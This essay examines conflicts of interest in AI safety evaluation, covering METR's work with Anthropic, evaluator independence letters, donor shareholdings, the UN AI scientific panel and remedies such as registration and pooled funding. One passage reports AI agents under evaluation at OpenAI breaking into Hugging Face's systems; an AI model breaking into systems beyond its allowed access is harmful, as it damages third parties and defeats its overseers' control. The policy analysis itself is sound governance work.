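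Readers may also wonder whether disclosure was enough in that case. METR could have taken the person off the project.

The gap concerning ties to competitors is real but so far mostly hypothetical. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025. OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the work. Bak-Coleman accepts that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. When American heart associations write clinical guidelines, they treat a tie to the maker of a competing drug as relevant. A panel member with such a tie may join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations it affects.

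AI Evaluator Forum's later public letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September 2026), is stricter in places. It covers evaluators who work inside AI companies, and it rules out ownership or governance by any of the leading AI companies, other significant business with them, and payment that depends on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to have the access of a highly privileged employee, full editorial control, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report. The letter does not forbid ordinary fees, and it doesn't specify whether "owned" covers a minority stake like the one Anthropic bought in Goodfire.

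### Donors with shares in AI companies

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects more broadly to money that reaches evaluators indirectly. He describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluator were called "Cleaner Futures".

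Suppose a hypothetical donor owns $500 million of shares in an AI company and gives an evaluator $5 million a year. If a critical report lowered the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $5 million, as much as the annual grant. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. These donors no longer gain personally, but the charity's budget still depends on the share price, and the evaluator's next grant may too.

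None of the conference or journal rules described earlier clearly requires authors to disclose what their donors own. An author who named the foundation would have complied.

Bak-Coleman does not show that a donor has changed an evaluation. He says his point is about structure and public trust rather than anyone's intentions. He borrows a test from METR's own policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. The test is sensible, but people will reach different answers. The oil comparison also assumes that the donors want reassuring results, whereas many people fund AI safety work because they fear the technology.

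METR's report on Anthropic shows how hard it is to infer bias from a finding. Its estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could alarm regulators, but it may also have pleased investors, as Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public.

Other ties are social. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside, and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Disclosing the friendships doesn't make it easier for METR's staff to accuse a friend's employer of negligence.

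The forum does not appear to have replied in public to Bak-Coleman's criticisms of AEF-1. He published them only on December 3, 2026.

### The UN's scientific panel

Governments have tried to get independent advice by appointing their own experts. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The panel's 40 members, listed in the UN's *Panel Members*, serve unpaid and in a personal capacity, and some come from the private sector. The co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Citizen Portal, a news service that summarises public meetings, reports that a UN official promised safeguards against conflicts of interest, as the panel's founding resolution requires.

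Governments could not agree on how the AI panel should work and adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, a plenary of member states decides the conflict-of-interest policy. Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, complained that the AI panel's preliminary report named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or explaining how the panel managed members' interests.

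On September 21, 2026, the panel published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN's press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), called the panel's members independent experts. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, under the headline *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*.

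The UN does not appear to have published its own account of those conflicts or of what it did about them. The acknowledgement could therefore mean that members had declared their ties and officials had managed them, or that officials learned of the ties from a reporter.

A finding that criticises an AI company may still reflect a donor's influence. The brief said that OpenAI had overlooked basic security practices, and Bengio said the incident raised serious questions about how developers train AI agents. A donor with shares in a rival might welcome such criticism, and so might a donor who has long argued that humans could lose control of AI. A published register of members' interests would let readers consider these possibilities, but it would again have to include what the donors own.

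A panel with no financial ties would still depend on companies for information. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objects that the panel's claims about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model rested on two of Anthropic's own web pages and a blog post by a participant in Anthropic's project. The claims may well be right, but when a model is new, its developer may be the only one able to write about it.

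### The case for industry ties

This dependence is also the best argument for working with companies. Tests through a public interface can show how a model responds to questions, but not how its developer uses it internally. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from an AI governance research group, argues that employee-like access would let evaluators examine how a company monitors its AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. METR could compare the two versions of Anthropic's report and find the discrepancy only because the company gave it access, which an evaluator with no ties to declare would not have had.

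Companies also have expertise, since the people who invented a new training method usually understand it best. Bak-Coleman and colleagues themselves reject an absolute firewall, because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get and helps turn their ideas into products and policies.

Meta reported spending $43.8 billion on research and development in 2024. Federal grants for the study of misinformation and disinformation totaled $267 million over the four years of the Biden administration, which is what Meta spent on research and development in a little over two days at its 2024 rate. Most of Meta's budget has nothing to do with studying harms, but even a small share of it would exceed what independent researchers can raise.

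These are good reasons to accept access and sometimes funding from a company, but weaker reasons to let it veto publication or choose who gets access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says outside assessments can add expertise and independent methods, but that its members use them "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to the developer.

### Remedies beyond disclosure

Statements describing the sponsor's role in a study would be the easiest improvement. FAccT's 2023 requirement covered who designed the study and who approved the manuscript. For AI evaluations, the statement could also cover who chose the test, who could redact the report and whether the company did so. METR already reports most of this. Such statements would reveal many problems of design and access, but only in published work.

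Publication rights would go further. The AI Evaluator Forum wants companies to allow the release of findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only certain interests, such as security, customers' information and intellectual property. Anthropic's reason for its redactions would probably qualify. A time limit would at least make the evidence public eventually, although evidence about a fast-moving technology loses much of its value within a year. Cotra (2026) explains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators' verdicts are a poor substitute for the evidence. Researchers have no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outsiders need the evidence to judge whether an evaluator's method made sense.

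Study registration, which deals with missing results, has the best record in medicine, but AI companies could evade it more easily. A drug trial takes years and needs hundreds of patients, while a company can test a chatbot overnight and register the study only if it likes the result. Even honest registration has limits. In the collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 election, one registered study disclosed about three dozen departures from its plan, but readers learned only later that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content during the study. Registration would work better for outside evaluators, who could register their tests before the company gives them access. For internal research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest legally requiring companies to disclose at least which experiments they have run.

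Recusal suits cases where one person's tie is the problem. An evaluator negotiating for a job at a company should leave the team that assesses it. The heart associations' rule offers a milder option for experts whose knowledge a panel needs. For the UN panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed limiting each working group to three experts with industry ties and creating a separate council for companies. Recusal is much less useful when the whole organisation has the tie, such as a donor or a shared office. It can also leave a small field short of qualified people.

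Audits with penalties would make disclosures more accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to check past papers, keep a shared database of conflicts and retract papers whose authors failed to disclose. If a journal checked a random 5% of papers, an author who hid a tie in five papers would have about a 23% chance of having at least one checked. That might change habits if the penalty were serious. Audits would not address industrial selection or unpublished results.

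Pooled funding would stop a company from rewarding or punishing a particular evaluator. A proposal on Tech Policy Press would have the leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, because philanthropy is unpredictable and insufficient. It would ask the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together. If the Forum also chose the evaluators, the companies would still share an interest in lenient assessments. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate institution to accredit and fund evaluators. This would be a better arrangement if the companies could not control the institution's board.

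Guaranteed access would remove evaluators' fear of not being invited back. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an organisation that campaigns on AI risks, draft rules would extend this to the models' weights, the computers that run them and every level of access a developer gives its own employees. A company could not withdraw such access after a critical report. But these powers belong to the Commission, so a university laboratory or a nonprofit such as METR would probably benefit only if the Commission appointed it.
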